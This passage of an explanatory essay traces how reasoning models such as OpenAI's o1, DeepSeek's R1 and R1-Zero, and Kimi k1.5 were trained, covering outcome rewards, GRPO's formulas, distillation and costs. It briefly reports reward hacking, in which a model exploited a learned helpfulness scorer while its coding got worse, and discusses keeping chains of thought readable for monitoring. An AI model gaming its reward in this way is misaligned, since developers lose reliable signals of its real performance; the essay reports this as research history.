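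**The limits of data.** If people rarely write down their full thinking, imitation can't teach a model much about it, and the model has to learn from its own attempts. That supports (b). Schulman added that a good model's output was already better than most of the web, so it made sense to spend more compute on letting the model think and less on imitation. Scale AI's *The Future of AI Systems and Language Models*, a summary of a conversation with Sutskever, notes that specialized fields have much less data than language in general. These arguments don't favor one kind of reward over another, because a person or a trained model could score the steps of a chain of thought that nobody had written before, just as a program could check its answer.

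**Early results at OpenAI** were the strongest grounds for anyone who had access to them, and they convinced Lightman and Brown. But OpenAI has not disclosed what it rewarded, so outsiders can't tell whether the results supported (c). The results also make the later statements less impressive as predictions, because by May 2024 an OpenAI researcher could have been extrapolating from a working system, whereas in late 2021 Sutskever was forecasting something no one had yet achieved.

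Among published work, DeepMind's 2022 results would have supported a cautious prediction that outcome rewards were worth scaling up. Other experiments had produced small gains, so few people would have been confident in that prediction.

### Forecasting scores without forecasting a method

Forecasts of test scores from this period are much more precise, but they don't address whether rewarding correct answers would teach models to reason at length. When the MATH test appeared in January 2021, the best model solved about 7% of its problems. The test's creators found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and wrote that substantial progress would need "algorithmic improvements, rather than just scale".

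In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI systems' scores on benchmarks. They expected a best score of about 13% on MATH by June 2022 and considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI forecasting. The best score by then was 50%. Steinhardt himself had forecast an even lower score than the forecasters, although he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues.

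That 50% matches the score of Google's Minerva with voting, and Minerva's single-answer score of 33.6% was also far above the forecast. The forecasters badly underestimated progress, which came from better data, a larger model and voting, without any reward for correct answers.

A forecaster could therefore have predicted 50% correctly without any insight into reinforcement learning. Steinhardt's next attempt shows that people could improve at such forecasts. In mid-2022 he predicted scores for July 2023, and the result on MATH fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, close to the middle. The MATH paper had been more specific about the cause. It said that scale alone would not be enough, but the "algorithmic improvements" it called for could mean anything from voting to process rewards.

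Scores kept rising for several reasons before OpenAI released a reasoning model. According to Aschenbrenner, GPT-4's score on MATH rose from about 50% at its release to 72% by mid-2024. Schulman attributed this gain to improvements in post-training.

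## September to December 2024: OpenAI's o1 and the attempts to explain it

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. It also published test results for the stronger o1, which it released on 5 December. The results left little doubt about claim (a), that language models can gain from longer thinking. But OpenAI described the training in only a few sentences, and outsiders spent the rest of the year trying to infer the method from interviews, prices and a handful of published chains of thought.

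### The results

In its announcement, OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME with one answer per problem, 83% with a vote and 93% with reranking, while GPT-4o scored 12%. The 93% score would have placed o1 among the top 500 students in the United States.

The 12% matches neither of the appendix's figures for GPT-4o, 9.3% with one answer and 13.4% with a vote, but the difference is trivial compared with the jump to 74%. Confusing single-answer scores with voting scores matters more. At an OpenAI event in October, the researcher Ahmed El-Kishky gave the scores as about 13% for GPT-4o, 56–57% for o1-preview and 83% for o1, which are all voting scores. With a single answer, o1-preview, the model that people could use, scored 44.6%.

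| Test, one answer per question | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| Expert-level physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| Expert-level chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| Expert-level biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |

The gains were uneven. Accuracy rose by 33 points in physics but by fewer than 8 in biology. When people compared anonymous responses from GPT-4o and o1-preview, they strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks.

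OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same rules as the human contestants. It had ten hours for six problems and could submit 50 programs for each. The system wrote many more programs and chose which to submit using the contest's public tests, tests the model wrote and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, while choosing at random would have scored about 156, so sampling and reranking still helped a model that had already learned to think at length. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

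### Two charts without numbers

The announcement's best-known figure is a pair of charts showing o1's AIME accuracy rising steadily with the logarithm of training compute and of test-time compute. Neither compute axis has numbers.

If accuracy rises by ten points each time compute doubles, going from 40% to 70% takes 8 times as much compute. If it rises by ten points each time compute grows tenfold, it takes 1,000 times as much. On a logarithmic axis without numbers, the two cases can look identical. Readers could therefore see that accuracy had kept rising over the range OpenAI tested, but not how much compute the rise had taken or how much further anyone could afford to push it. In the team's interview with Sequoia Capital, Noam Brown said that thinking for longer clearly brings diminishing returns.

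OpenAI also did not explain how it varied the compute in the test-time chart. The announcement mentions a "maximal test-time compute setting", which could have been a limit on the length of the chain of thought or on the number of alternatives that a search program explored at each step. Much of the argument that autumn was about which of these very different systems OpenAI had built.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the reward

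OpenAI did not disclose the reward used to train o1 in its September announcement. It described the method as a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively. OpenAI (2024) was no more specific in the system card that accompanied the full release in December. Jerry Tworek, a research lead at the company, said only that o1 used a completely new optimization algorithm and a new dataset made for it.

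The most direct evidence came on 6 December, in a broadcast about *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, a new OpenAI product that lets customers train o1 models on their own problems. One presenter explained that the model gets space to think, "and then we grade the final answer". Training strengthens the lines of thinking that led to correct answers and weakens those that didn't. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, said the product used the reinforcement-learning algorithms that had taken the company's models from advanced high-school level to expert level. A presenter said it was the same technique OpenAI used internally to train models such as GPT-4o and the o1 series.

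The demonstration used about 1,100 case reports of rare genetic diseases. Given a patient's symptoms, the model had to list the genes that might be responsible, most likely first, and explain its choice. The grader scored only the list, giving 1 if the right gene came first, about 0.7 if it came second, and less if it came lower. The smaller, cheaper o1-mini put the right gene first in under 18% of test cases before training and 31% after. The full o1 did so in 25% without this training. OpenAI's guide to the product, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, describes sampling several answers to each prompt, grading each one and applying a policy-gradient update, which follows the same basic rule as the example of the primes below 20.

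This is strong evidence that OpenAI used outcome rewards, but not that it used only those. GPT-4o does not write a long chain of thought before answering, so "the same technique" may have meant reinforcement learning with graded answers in general. Customers also start from a model that can already reason, and OpenAI could have used additional rewards to train it to do so.

Even an outcome reward can require some judgement, because a simple program may not recognize that 0.05 and 1/20 are the same answer. According to Lambert's slides *Thoughts on reasoning*, OpenAI used a specialized language model to extract answers for grading, but early attempts to copy the method could start with ordinary code.

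### Less direct evidence

The o1 team recalled that the model began to backtrack once they let it think for longer, which suggests a simple method, and Brown called the approach clean and scalable. At the October event, Giambattista Parascandolo made much the same argument as McGrew, and said the solution was to have the model develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning. El-Kishky listed error correction among the behaviours that emerged from that training. These accounts are evidence against the idea that OpenAI mainly had the model imitate human reasoning or wrote the corrections for it. They don't show what OpenAI rewarded, because backtracking could also emerge in a model rewarded for individual steps.

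OpenAI's treatment of the chain of thought is another clue. It hid the raw text from users, partly for competitive reasons and partly to keep it useful for monitoring the model. The company argued that monitoring works only if the model is free to express its thoughts "in unaltered form", so OpenAI could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or users' preferences. In a later interview, summarized in *Decomposing OpenAI Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar argument for leaving the chain of thought unsupervised.

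This gave OpenAI a reason to avoid grading the reasoning. But OpenAI could avoid rewarding agreeable thoughts and still reward correct algebra. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them, so at least some training shaped the model's chain of thought.

The uneven test results also suggest, but only weakly, that OpenAI rewarded correct answers. If it did, we would expect o1 to improve most in subjects where answers are easy to check, and it improved most in mathematics, physics and programming. Brown had a different explanation. In these subjects it is often much easier to recognize a solution than to find one, so a model benefits from trying more ideas, however its developers trained it.

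OpenAI may have rewarded more than correct answers when it trained o1. It had built a learned scoring function that beat a majority vote by ten points on the AIME, and it could have used that scorer in training, or the step labels from its 2023 work on process rewards. Correct final results were probably o1's main reward, at least for problems with checkable answers, but nobody outside OpenAI could rule out additional rewards.

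### Four candidate explanations

The most systematic outside analysis was *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a talk that autumn by Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter of Cornell University. It drew on published research, conversations with experts and rumours from social media. Rush and Ritter started from one sentence in OpenAI's announcement, which described a reinforcement-learning algorithm that used the chain of thought and was "highly data-efficient". They inferred from the mention of reinforcement learning that the training signal came from problems with verifiable answers, and from the mention of the chain of thought that the extra test-time compute went into one stream of tokens. They took "data-efficient" to mean that the set of problems was limited.

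The last inference is the weakest, because the phrase could also mean that the method needs few human labels, or just that the model learns more from each token than in ordinary pretraining.

Rush and Ritter then compared four possible mechanisms, which they called "suspects":

| Suspect | How training would work | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Sample many chains of thought and train on those that reach the right answer | Very simple; had worked in earlier studies | No evidence that it teaches a model to plan or correct itself; wasteful |
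| Process rewards | Use a model that scores steps to guide the sampling, then train on successful results | Step scores had proved effective | Might not be enough for planning; the writer and the scorer would have to merge into one chain of thought |
| Search, as in AlphaZero | Use guided search to find solutions, then train both the model and its guide on the results | A famous success in games; could absorb more training compute | Complex; costly to keep many branches open; at odds with OpenAI's comments |
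| Learning to correct | Start from a failed attempt, find a successful correction and train on the whole text | Would teach correction directly; needs only one model at test time | Complex training; little evidence |

"Guess and check" is the expert-iteration loop used in STaR and ReST-EM. The objection to it was fair, but the earlier studies used short solutions and mostly easy problems, so they had barely tested whether it could produce long, self-correcting reasoning. Rush reportedly considered some form of process reward the most likely explanation.

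One approach to teaching a model to correct itself was to run a tree search, write out its path as a single text with the dead ends left in, and train the model on that text. The writer Gwern proposed a method that needed less computation, which was to take a wrong chain of thought, insert a phrase such as "wait, that's wrong" at a random point, add a few more failed ideas, and finish with a correct one. Rush and Ritter noted that a model trained on corrections may learn to ignore the failed attempt and simply write the correct one, and that the mistakes in the examples may differ from the ones it makes itself. Training on corrections also fits poorly with the o1 team's account, in which nobody had to demonstrate backtracking.

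Some commentators combined several possible explanations. The channel AI Explained published a video commentary, *o1*, within days of the release. It proposed that OpenAI had sampled thousands of varied chains of thought, graded them automatically and trained the model on the ones that reached correct answers. The presenter linked this to STaR, but also guessed that OpenAI had graded the individual steps, mostly because o1 looked like the natural next step that OpenAI's 2023 paper on process rewards had mentioned.

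### Lambert changes his mind

Nathan Lambert's two posts show how the same evidence could support opposite conclusions. In September, in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, he proposed that OpenAI had used process rewards in training and a shallow search at test time. For each step, o1 would write several candidates, rate them and continue from the best. He had three main reasons:

- **The price.** OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, including the hidden ones. Lambert doubted that the model was larger than GPT-4o, so he suspected that it did extra work for each token it delivered.
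- **The test-time chart.** A search program has an obvious dial for compute, the number of branches. An ordinary language model just writes until it stops.
- **The self-correction.** In Lambert's experience, language models that went wrong stuck to their errors. He thought a model would find it extremely hard to correct itself unless something was grading its steps.

OpenAI had already told developers that o1 was "a model" and "not a system". To fit this description, Lambert supposed that one model both wrote the steps and scored them. He also noted that the published chains of thought rambled forward to an answer, and that going back to edit earlier text would be harder to run for many users.

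In December, after watching Rush's talk, he asked in a second Interconnects post whether OpenAI could have built o1 without process rewards or any search beyond reinforcement learning itself, and he now thought it had.

Lambert described how to draw the test-time chart from ordinary sampling, without a setting that controls how long the model thinks. He credited Hamish Ivison and Dylan Patel with helping to firm up the idea. Researchers ask the model each question many times, sort the responses by length, and calculate the accuracy for each range of lengths. They need enough responses to every question in each range, or the long responses will come mostly from hard questions and longer thinking will appear to make the model worse. The chart is therefore possible without search, although OpenAI's mention of a maximal setting suggests that it had some control over the amount of thinking.

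Lambert also argued that the training signal came from problems with measurable outcomes, such as mathematics questions, code with unit tests and instructions with checkable constraints. But he still did not believe checking answers was enough. He assumed that when o1 failed during training, other language models found where its reasoning had gone wrong and supplied a better next step for it to continue from. He called this similar in spirit to process rewards, and thought OpenAI might have used actual process rewards to create its first examples.

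So a few weeks before DeepSeek published its evidence for claim (c), that rewarding the final answer is enough, Lambert came close to making the same claim, but he still kept some help with the steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero later worked without that help, which undermines his September argument that self-correction needs a grader at every step. R1-Zero's success doesn't show how OpenAI trained o1, because OpenAI could have used a more complicated method even though a simpler one works.

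Lambert also accused OpenAI of presenting o1 in a way meant to make people think it used search. The company's hints about planning had encouraged that belief, but its plainest statement, that o1 was a model and not a system, suggested that it did not. A reader who commented on the post had at first taken that statement literally, and had abandoned the literal reading only after seeing Lambert's earlier posts. The reader pointed out that every chain of thought OpenAI had published was a single sequence, with no sign of parallel branches.

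### Early attempts to reproduce o1

In September Lambert expected an open copy of o1 to be harder to make than one of ChatGPT. He thought it would need good process reward models and perhaps thousands of expensive examples of reasoning written by experts. By early December he could list several models that reasoned at length, including R1-Lite from DeepSeek and QwQ from the Chinese company Alibaba.

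QwQ-32B-Preview, released in November, had 32 billion parameters. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a later Chinese reasoning model, lists QwQ's scores as 50% on the 2024 AIME and 90.6% on a set of 500 MATH problems. OpenAI had reported 44.6% and 85.5% for o1-preview. Different teams ran the tests, so the comparison is inexact, but a fairly small model had roughly matched o1-preview within three months of its release. The scores don't show whether QwQ's developers had used answer checks, step rewards or another model's reasoning.

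Copying another model turned out to be easy. One group that had set out to rediscover OpenAI's method then tried a shortcut called distillation. It collected long chains of thought through o1's public interface and fine-tuned a base model on them. Trained on a few tens of thousands of examples, the model beat o1-preview on the AIME. The group warned that many replication efforts were using distillation without disclosing it. A good score was therefore poor evidence that a team had worked out how to produce such reasoning itself. But the result showed that a base model could pick up the long, self-correcting style from relatively few examples, which suggests that it already had much of the underlying ability.

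By the end of the year, researchers had not settled on a simple method for reproducing o1. In December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) set out a roadmap with four components: initial model preparation, reward design, search, and reinforcement learning. Including search was still mainstream three months after o1's release.

The best public sign that less might be enough was Tülu 3, a set of openly documented models that the Allen Institute for AI, where Lambert worked, released in November. Its developers named training against automatic checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Havrilla and colleagues had already trained Llama 2 in a similar way, but others adopted the new name. After OpenAI's December broadcast, Lambert described the techniques behind Tülu 3 as "very similar" to those of OpenAI's new product.

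Lambert wrote in his December post that the team had left this training running for much longer than was useful for a general-purpose model. He said the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" in the middle of its chain of thought, sometimes more than once, even though the reward depended only on outcomes.

This was an anecdote, and Lambert did not report how often it happened or whether the checks caught any mistakes. Tülu 3 had also already learned from many example responses, which may have contained such phrases. But it was the first public hint, outside OpenAI, that outcome rewards alone could bring out the behaviour in claim (d). Lambert thought the next step was to train this way for longer, on a wider variety of tasks, without the model becoming incoherent.

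## January 2025: DeepSeek and Kimi publish the method

In January 2025, two Chinese companies published reports within days of each other on how to train a reasoning model by rewarding correct answers. DeepSeek released R1 and R1-Zero with a report on their training, and Moonshot AI published a report on Kimi k1.5. Neither company's final method used process rewards or tree search. Only R1-Zero went straight from predicting text to reinforcement learning, without first imitating example solutions, so it is the best test of claims (c) and (d), that rewarding the final answer is enough and that long, self-correcting reasoning then arises without being taught. In September, DeepSeek added many details in the *Nature* version of its report, by Guo and colleagues, and in the supplement.

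### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek had trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code and some answers written by OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek put each training question into a short template with instructions to write the reasoning first and the answer second, each between its own pair of markers. The template included no instructions to reflect, check the work or try other approaches.

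A program could check the answer to every question:

| Subject | Questions | What earned the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | A final number, expression or equation that matched the reference |
| Programming | 17,000 | Code that passed a set of tests |
| Science | 22,000 | The right option in a multiple-choice question |
| Logic | 15,000 | The right option or number |

The math problems ranged from regional contests to international olympiads, but DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to check. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The model also earned a format reward for using the markers as instructed. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a learned reward model because it expected R1-Zero to find and exploit the reward model's mistakes.

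Training repeated this loop:

1. The model writes 16 responses to each of 512 questions, 8,192 responses in all.
2. Programs check the answers and the layout.
3. GRPO compares each response's reward with the rewards of the other responses to the same question.
4. The training program shuffles the responses into 16 smaller batches and updates the model once on each.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for a little over 10,000 updates, using more than 5 million responses. A single pass through DeepSeekMath's questions would have produced even more responses, but each was limited to 1,024 tokens. R1-Zero's limit was 32,768 tokens, which DeepSeek doubled at update 8,200.

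### From rewards to updates: GRPO

In the policy-gradient rule, the reward minus a baseline determines how strongly training pushes an answer's probability up or down. GRPO uses the average reward of the group as the baseline, where a group is all the responses to one question. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. The result is the advantage of response i:

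A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a group has eight responses and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, so the correct responses are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The average squared distance from the mean is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (This ignores the format reward. Once every response follows the layout, that reward is the same for all of them, and subtracting the mean removes it.)

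The advantages depend on how often the model succeeds:

| Correct responses out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

GRPO strongly reinforces a rare correct answer to a hard question and equally strongly discourages a rare wrong answer to an easy one. Subtracting the mean produces this effect, and dividing by the standard deviation strengthens it. Lambert treats the division as a trade-off because it gives extra weight to questions that nearly all the responses get right or nearly all get wrong. He also notes that GRPO usually needs many more samples per question than other methods, because an advantage is meaningful only relative to the rest of the group.

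Training then adjusts the model's parameters to increase the following quantity, averaged over the group and over many questions:

min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D_i

with ρ_i = p_now / p_old and D_i = p_ref / p_now − log(p_ref / p_now) − 1

Here p_now is the probability the model currently gives to response i, p_old is the probability it gave when it generated the response, and p_ref is the probability the reference model, a saved earlier copy, gives to it.

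The ratio ρ_i measures how much more or less likely the response has become since the model wrote it. It starts at 1, but the responses are split among 16 updates, so by the last one the model has changed 15 times. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making a correct response more likely stops increasing the first term once the response is 1.2 times as likely as when the model wrote it. For a wrong response, making it less likely stops increasing the term at 0.8 times. The "min" applies this limit only to changes in the intended direction. If updates on other responses have made a correct response less likely, training can still make it more likely again.

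D_i penalizes the model for drifting from the reference model. It is zero if both models give the response the same probability, 0.31 if the reference gives it twice the probability that the model does, and 0.19 if the reference gives it half. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 updates. The penalty therefore restrained sudden changes, but the model could still move far from its starting point over thousands of updates.

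Every token in a response gets the same advantage, as *VeriGate* points out. In exchange for this coarse signal, GRPO saves the cost of PPO's value network, which is usually about as large as the model in training. (With careful tuning, PPO came close to GRPO in DeepSeek's own comparison.)

In the original 2024 version by Shao and colleagues, each token has its own ratio, and the formula averages over the tokens of each response. A wrong response of 10,000 tokens then gets the same total weight as one of 1,000, so each of its tokens is penalized a tenth as much. That could encourage long wrong answers whether or not the extra length improves the reasoning.

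### What R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, compared with an average of 37.8% for the students who took the exam. (The first version of DeepSeek's report, in January, gave a final score of 71.0%.)

On the MATH test, which has five levels of difficulty, most of the later improvement came on the two hardest levels. Accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. It rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5. So later training mostly improved the model on problems it had been solving only some of the time, which are the ones where GRPO can compare successes with failures.

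The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to many thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. If responses that include a check are right more often, GRPO makes checking more likely, and checking takes more tokens. In one example DeepSeek published, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through an algebra problem, wrote "wait" several times and went back over its working.

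To measure this change, Guo and colleagues had three people choose words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". By the end of training, the model used five to seven times as many of these words. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the list includes "but" and "however", which are common in any argument, and because the total would rise with longer responses even if the share of reflective text stayed the same.

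The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after 8,000. Guo and colleagues concluded that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. However, the last increase roughly coincides with the doubling of the length limit at update 8,200, when both accuracy and response length jumped. The higher limit may have caused some of that increase.

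Nobody gave R1-Zero examples of self-correction during this training or rewarded it for correcting itself, so the result supports the first half of claim (d). But the base model had already been trained on text that contained self-correction, and R1-Zero's training evidently made the behavior much more frequent. We can't tell from these measurements how much of it was new.

### Mixed languages, and why R1 needed more training

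R1-Zero was a poor product because its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed Chinese and English, the main languages in the base model's data. Checking only the answer gives the same reward whatever language the reasoning is in, so training did not push the model towards text a person could follow. Companies like OpenAI that want to monitor models by reading their reasoning therefore can't rely on answer rewards alone to keep it readable.

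There is only slight evidence that switching languages helped the model reason. DeepSeek tested a language-consistency reward, which favours reasoning in the language of the question, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training continued. With it, the mixing stayed low, accuracy on mathematics was about the same, and accuracy on programming was slightly lower.

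Apart from readability, R1-Zero was weak at tasks that its training had not covered:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school olympiad, 2024 | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| Expert-level science (GPQA) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Code editing (Aider) | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% |
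| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| General requests, win rate (AlpacaEval) | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero scored higher than the finished R1 on the olympiad problems and the science questions. R1's additional training made little difference on the AIME but made the model much more appealing to users.

DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model, in four stages:

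1. It collected thousands of questions and kept R1-Zero's correct, readable responses. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more of it in the same way, and people checked the results. The base model then learned to imitate these examples.
2. Reinforcement learning followed, with answer checks and the language-consistency reward.
3. The resulting model wrote many more solutions, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole collection.
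4. A last round of reinforcement learning combined answer checks with two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

DeepSeek included the example reasoning in stage 1 mainly to benefit users. It had found that they preferred reasoning in the first person, so R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided pronouns. Guo and colleagues warn that this vivid style mostly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and could lead users to trust the model too much. R1's chatty manner is therefore not evidence for claim (d), though people often quote it as such.

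Stage 4 needed reward models because no program can check whether a poem or a piece of advice is good. These models also brought back reward hacking. In one of DeepSeek's runs, the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming problems.

DeepSeek also says it has shown that imitating human solutions first may limit a model's exploration. R1-Zero shows that this stage is unnecessary, but DeepSeek hasn't shown that the stage does harm, because it didn't publish a matching run that imitated human solutions first. R1 began by imitating examples and scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on the AIME, although those examples came from R1-Zero.

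DeepSeek-V3, in the first column of the table, is also an imperfect baseline for R1. The two share a base model, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that V3's later training used outputs from an earlier model in the R1 series. Those outputs may account for some of V3's 39.2% on the AIME, in which case the comparison understates what R1's training added.

### How R1 spends its tokens

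R1 adjusts the length of its reasoning to the problem without any explicit setting. It uses fewer than 100 tokens for a question like 1 + 1 and more than 18,000 for the hardest competition problems. Guo and colleagues suggest that the difference would be larger if training explicitly taught the model to budget its tokens. They also explain that voting did little to close GPT-4o's gap with R1 because answers generated independently can't correct each other's errors, whereas R1 can correct its earlier steps as it reasons.

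Even when it reasons at length, R1 sometimes gets stuck on a wrong line of argument. Its accuracy on the competition problems ranged from 73% in number theory to about 15% in combinatorial geometry.

Memorization can't explain most of R1's score on the 2024 AIME, because its score was close to that on the 2025 exam, which students took after R1 was trained. R1 solved 75% of the problems on one of the 2025 exam's two papers, compared with 80% for o1 and 22% for V3. DeepSeek also removed training text that shared ten-word sequences with its tests, but it admits that this can't catch paraphrases, so the 2025 exam is a better check.

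### Copying the reasoning into smaller models

DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller open models on the 800,000 examples from stage 3, with no reinforcement learning. This is distillation, the same shortcut that some groups had used to copy o1.

| Model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% |
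| R1-distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% |

The smallest model beat GPT-4o on mathematics but scored lower on expert-level science (33.8% to 49.9%) and competitive programming (16.9% to 32.9%). It had learned a way of working through problems but lacked the larger model's knowledge.

The last row shows a direct test of whether a smaller model could do as well through its own trial and error. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model the way it had trained R1-Zero, for more than 10,000 updates. The resulting model roughly matched QwQ, Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size, but scored more than 25 points below the distilled version.

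Imitation therefore works very well if the examples contain the checking and backtracking that human solutions leave out, but some model has to produce those examples first. Guo and colleagues concluded that distillation is the more efficient way to train small models, but that surpassing existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### What it cost

R1-Zero's training took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, or 101,000 GPU hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $202,000. R1 took another 41,000 GPU hours, plus 5,000 to create the fine-tuning data, which brings the total for both models to $294,000.

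These figures exclude the training of the base model, V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.788 million GPU hours for V3, or $5.576 million at the same price, so R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used under 4% as much compute as V3. The V3 figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. The R1 figures cover only the listed training runs and data creation, not DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model with other chips.

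The final run was cheap for a laboratory that already had a strong base model, but that doesn't mean a newcomer could have built R1 for $294,000 or that discovering the method cost so little.

### DeepSeek's failed attempts at step rewards and search

DeepSeek had tried both of the methods that many researchers expected to work. Guo and colleagues give three reasons for abandoning process reward models:

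- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labels are too expensive to collect in large numbers.
- A learned scorer leads to reward hacking. Retraining it to keep up takes more compute and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek's researchers agreed that process reward models are good at reranking finished answers and guiding a search, where OpenAI's 2023 results had been strongest. But they found that in large-scale reinforcement learning, the benefits were too small to justify the extra computation.

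This reversed DeepSeek's finding from a year earlier, when GRPO with step scores did best in the DeepSeekMath experiments. Those experiments used a much smaller model and short solutions, and they compared one learned scorer with another. A short algebra solution has fairly clear steps, while a 10,000-token chain of thought may contain guesses, abandoned attempts and corrections. Reward hacking also has more time to develop in a longer run.

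DeepSeek closely followed AlphaGo's example when it tried Monte Carlo tree search. It prompted the model to mark off its reasoning steps, searched for answers using a value model, then trained both models on the results and repeated the cycle.

The first obstacle was the number of possible continuations, which is far greater in language than in a board game. DeepSeek limited how many the program could explore from each point, but the search then tended to settle on a mediocre line of reasoning. The second obstacle was the value model, which DeepSeek found very hard to train well. It guided every step, so its errors affected everything the search produced. DeepSeek could not get its value model to improve with each cycle, as AlphaGo's had. It did find that search could help at test time with a value model trained in advance.

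Guo and colleagues write that these failures don't show the approaches to be "incapable of developing effective reasoning models". That caution is appropriate, because they published no scores for either attempt and did not say how much compute or effort went into them. Another team with a better value model or a better definition of a step might have succeeded. The evidence for claim (c) is that R1-Zero learned to reason well without either method.

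### Kimi k1.5

Moonshot AI reached a similar conclusion independently. *Kimi k1.5* reports scores of 77.5% on the AIME and 96.2% on 500 MATH problems, about the same as o1. It also reports 74.9% on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images. Moonshot's method used no value network, process rewards or Monte Carlo tree search.

Unlike DeepSeek with R1-Zero, Moonshot fine-tuned its model before reinforcement learning, using a small set of long chains of thought that demonstrated planning, checking, reflection and trying alternatives. The model's later self-correction is therefore weak evidence on whether such behaviour arises untaught. The result is better evidence for claim (c), since the reinforcement learning rewarded final answers.

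Moonshot's answer checks were also more complex than DeepSeek's. For mathematics, it trained a reward model to compare each answer with the reference answer, because the same answer can be written in different forms, such as a² − 4 and (a + 2)(a − 2). A version that reasoned before judging was right 98.5% of the time in spot checks, compared with 84.4% for a version that gave a score directly. The team removed questions whose answers a model could guess within eight tries without reasoning, so that lucky guesses would earn fewer rewards.

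The training objective was to maximize

average reward − τ × (distance between the new model and the current one)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and τ sets how strongly a change is penalized. The exact solution multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/τ), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If a model gets the sum of the primes below 20 right 25% of the time and τ is 1, the odds of a correct answer are multiplied by about 2.72, which raises its probability to about 48%.

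A language model can't jump straight to that solution, so training moves it in that direction with the following update, averaged over the sampled responses:

(r_i − mean reward) × ∇ log p_now − (τ/2) × ∇ (log(p_now / p_old))²

The first part is the policy-gradient rule with the group's mean as the baseline, which is also the core of GRPO. In the example with two correct responses out of eight, correct responses get a weight of +0.75 and incorrect ones −0.25, because Moonshot didn't divide by the standard deviation. The second part discourages large changes, as clipping and the reference penalty do in GRPO. The two companies derived their rules differently, but they do nearly the same thing.

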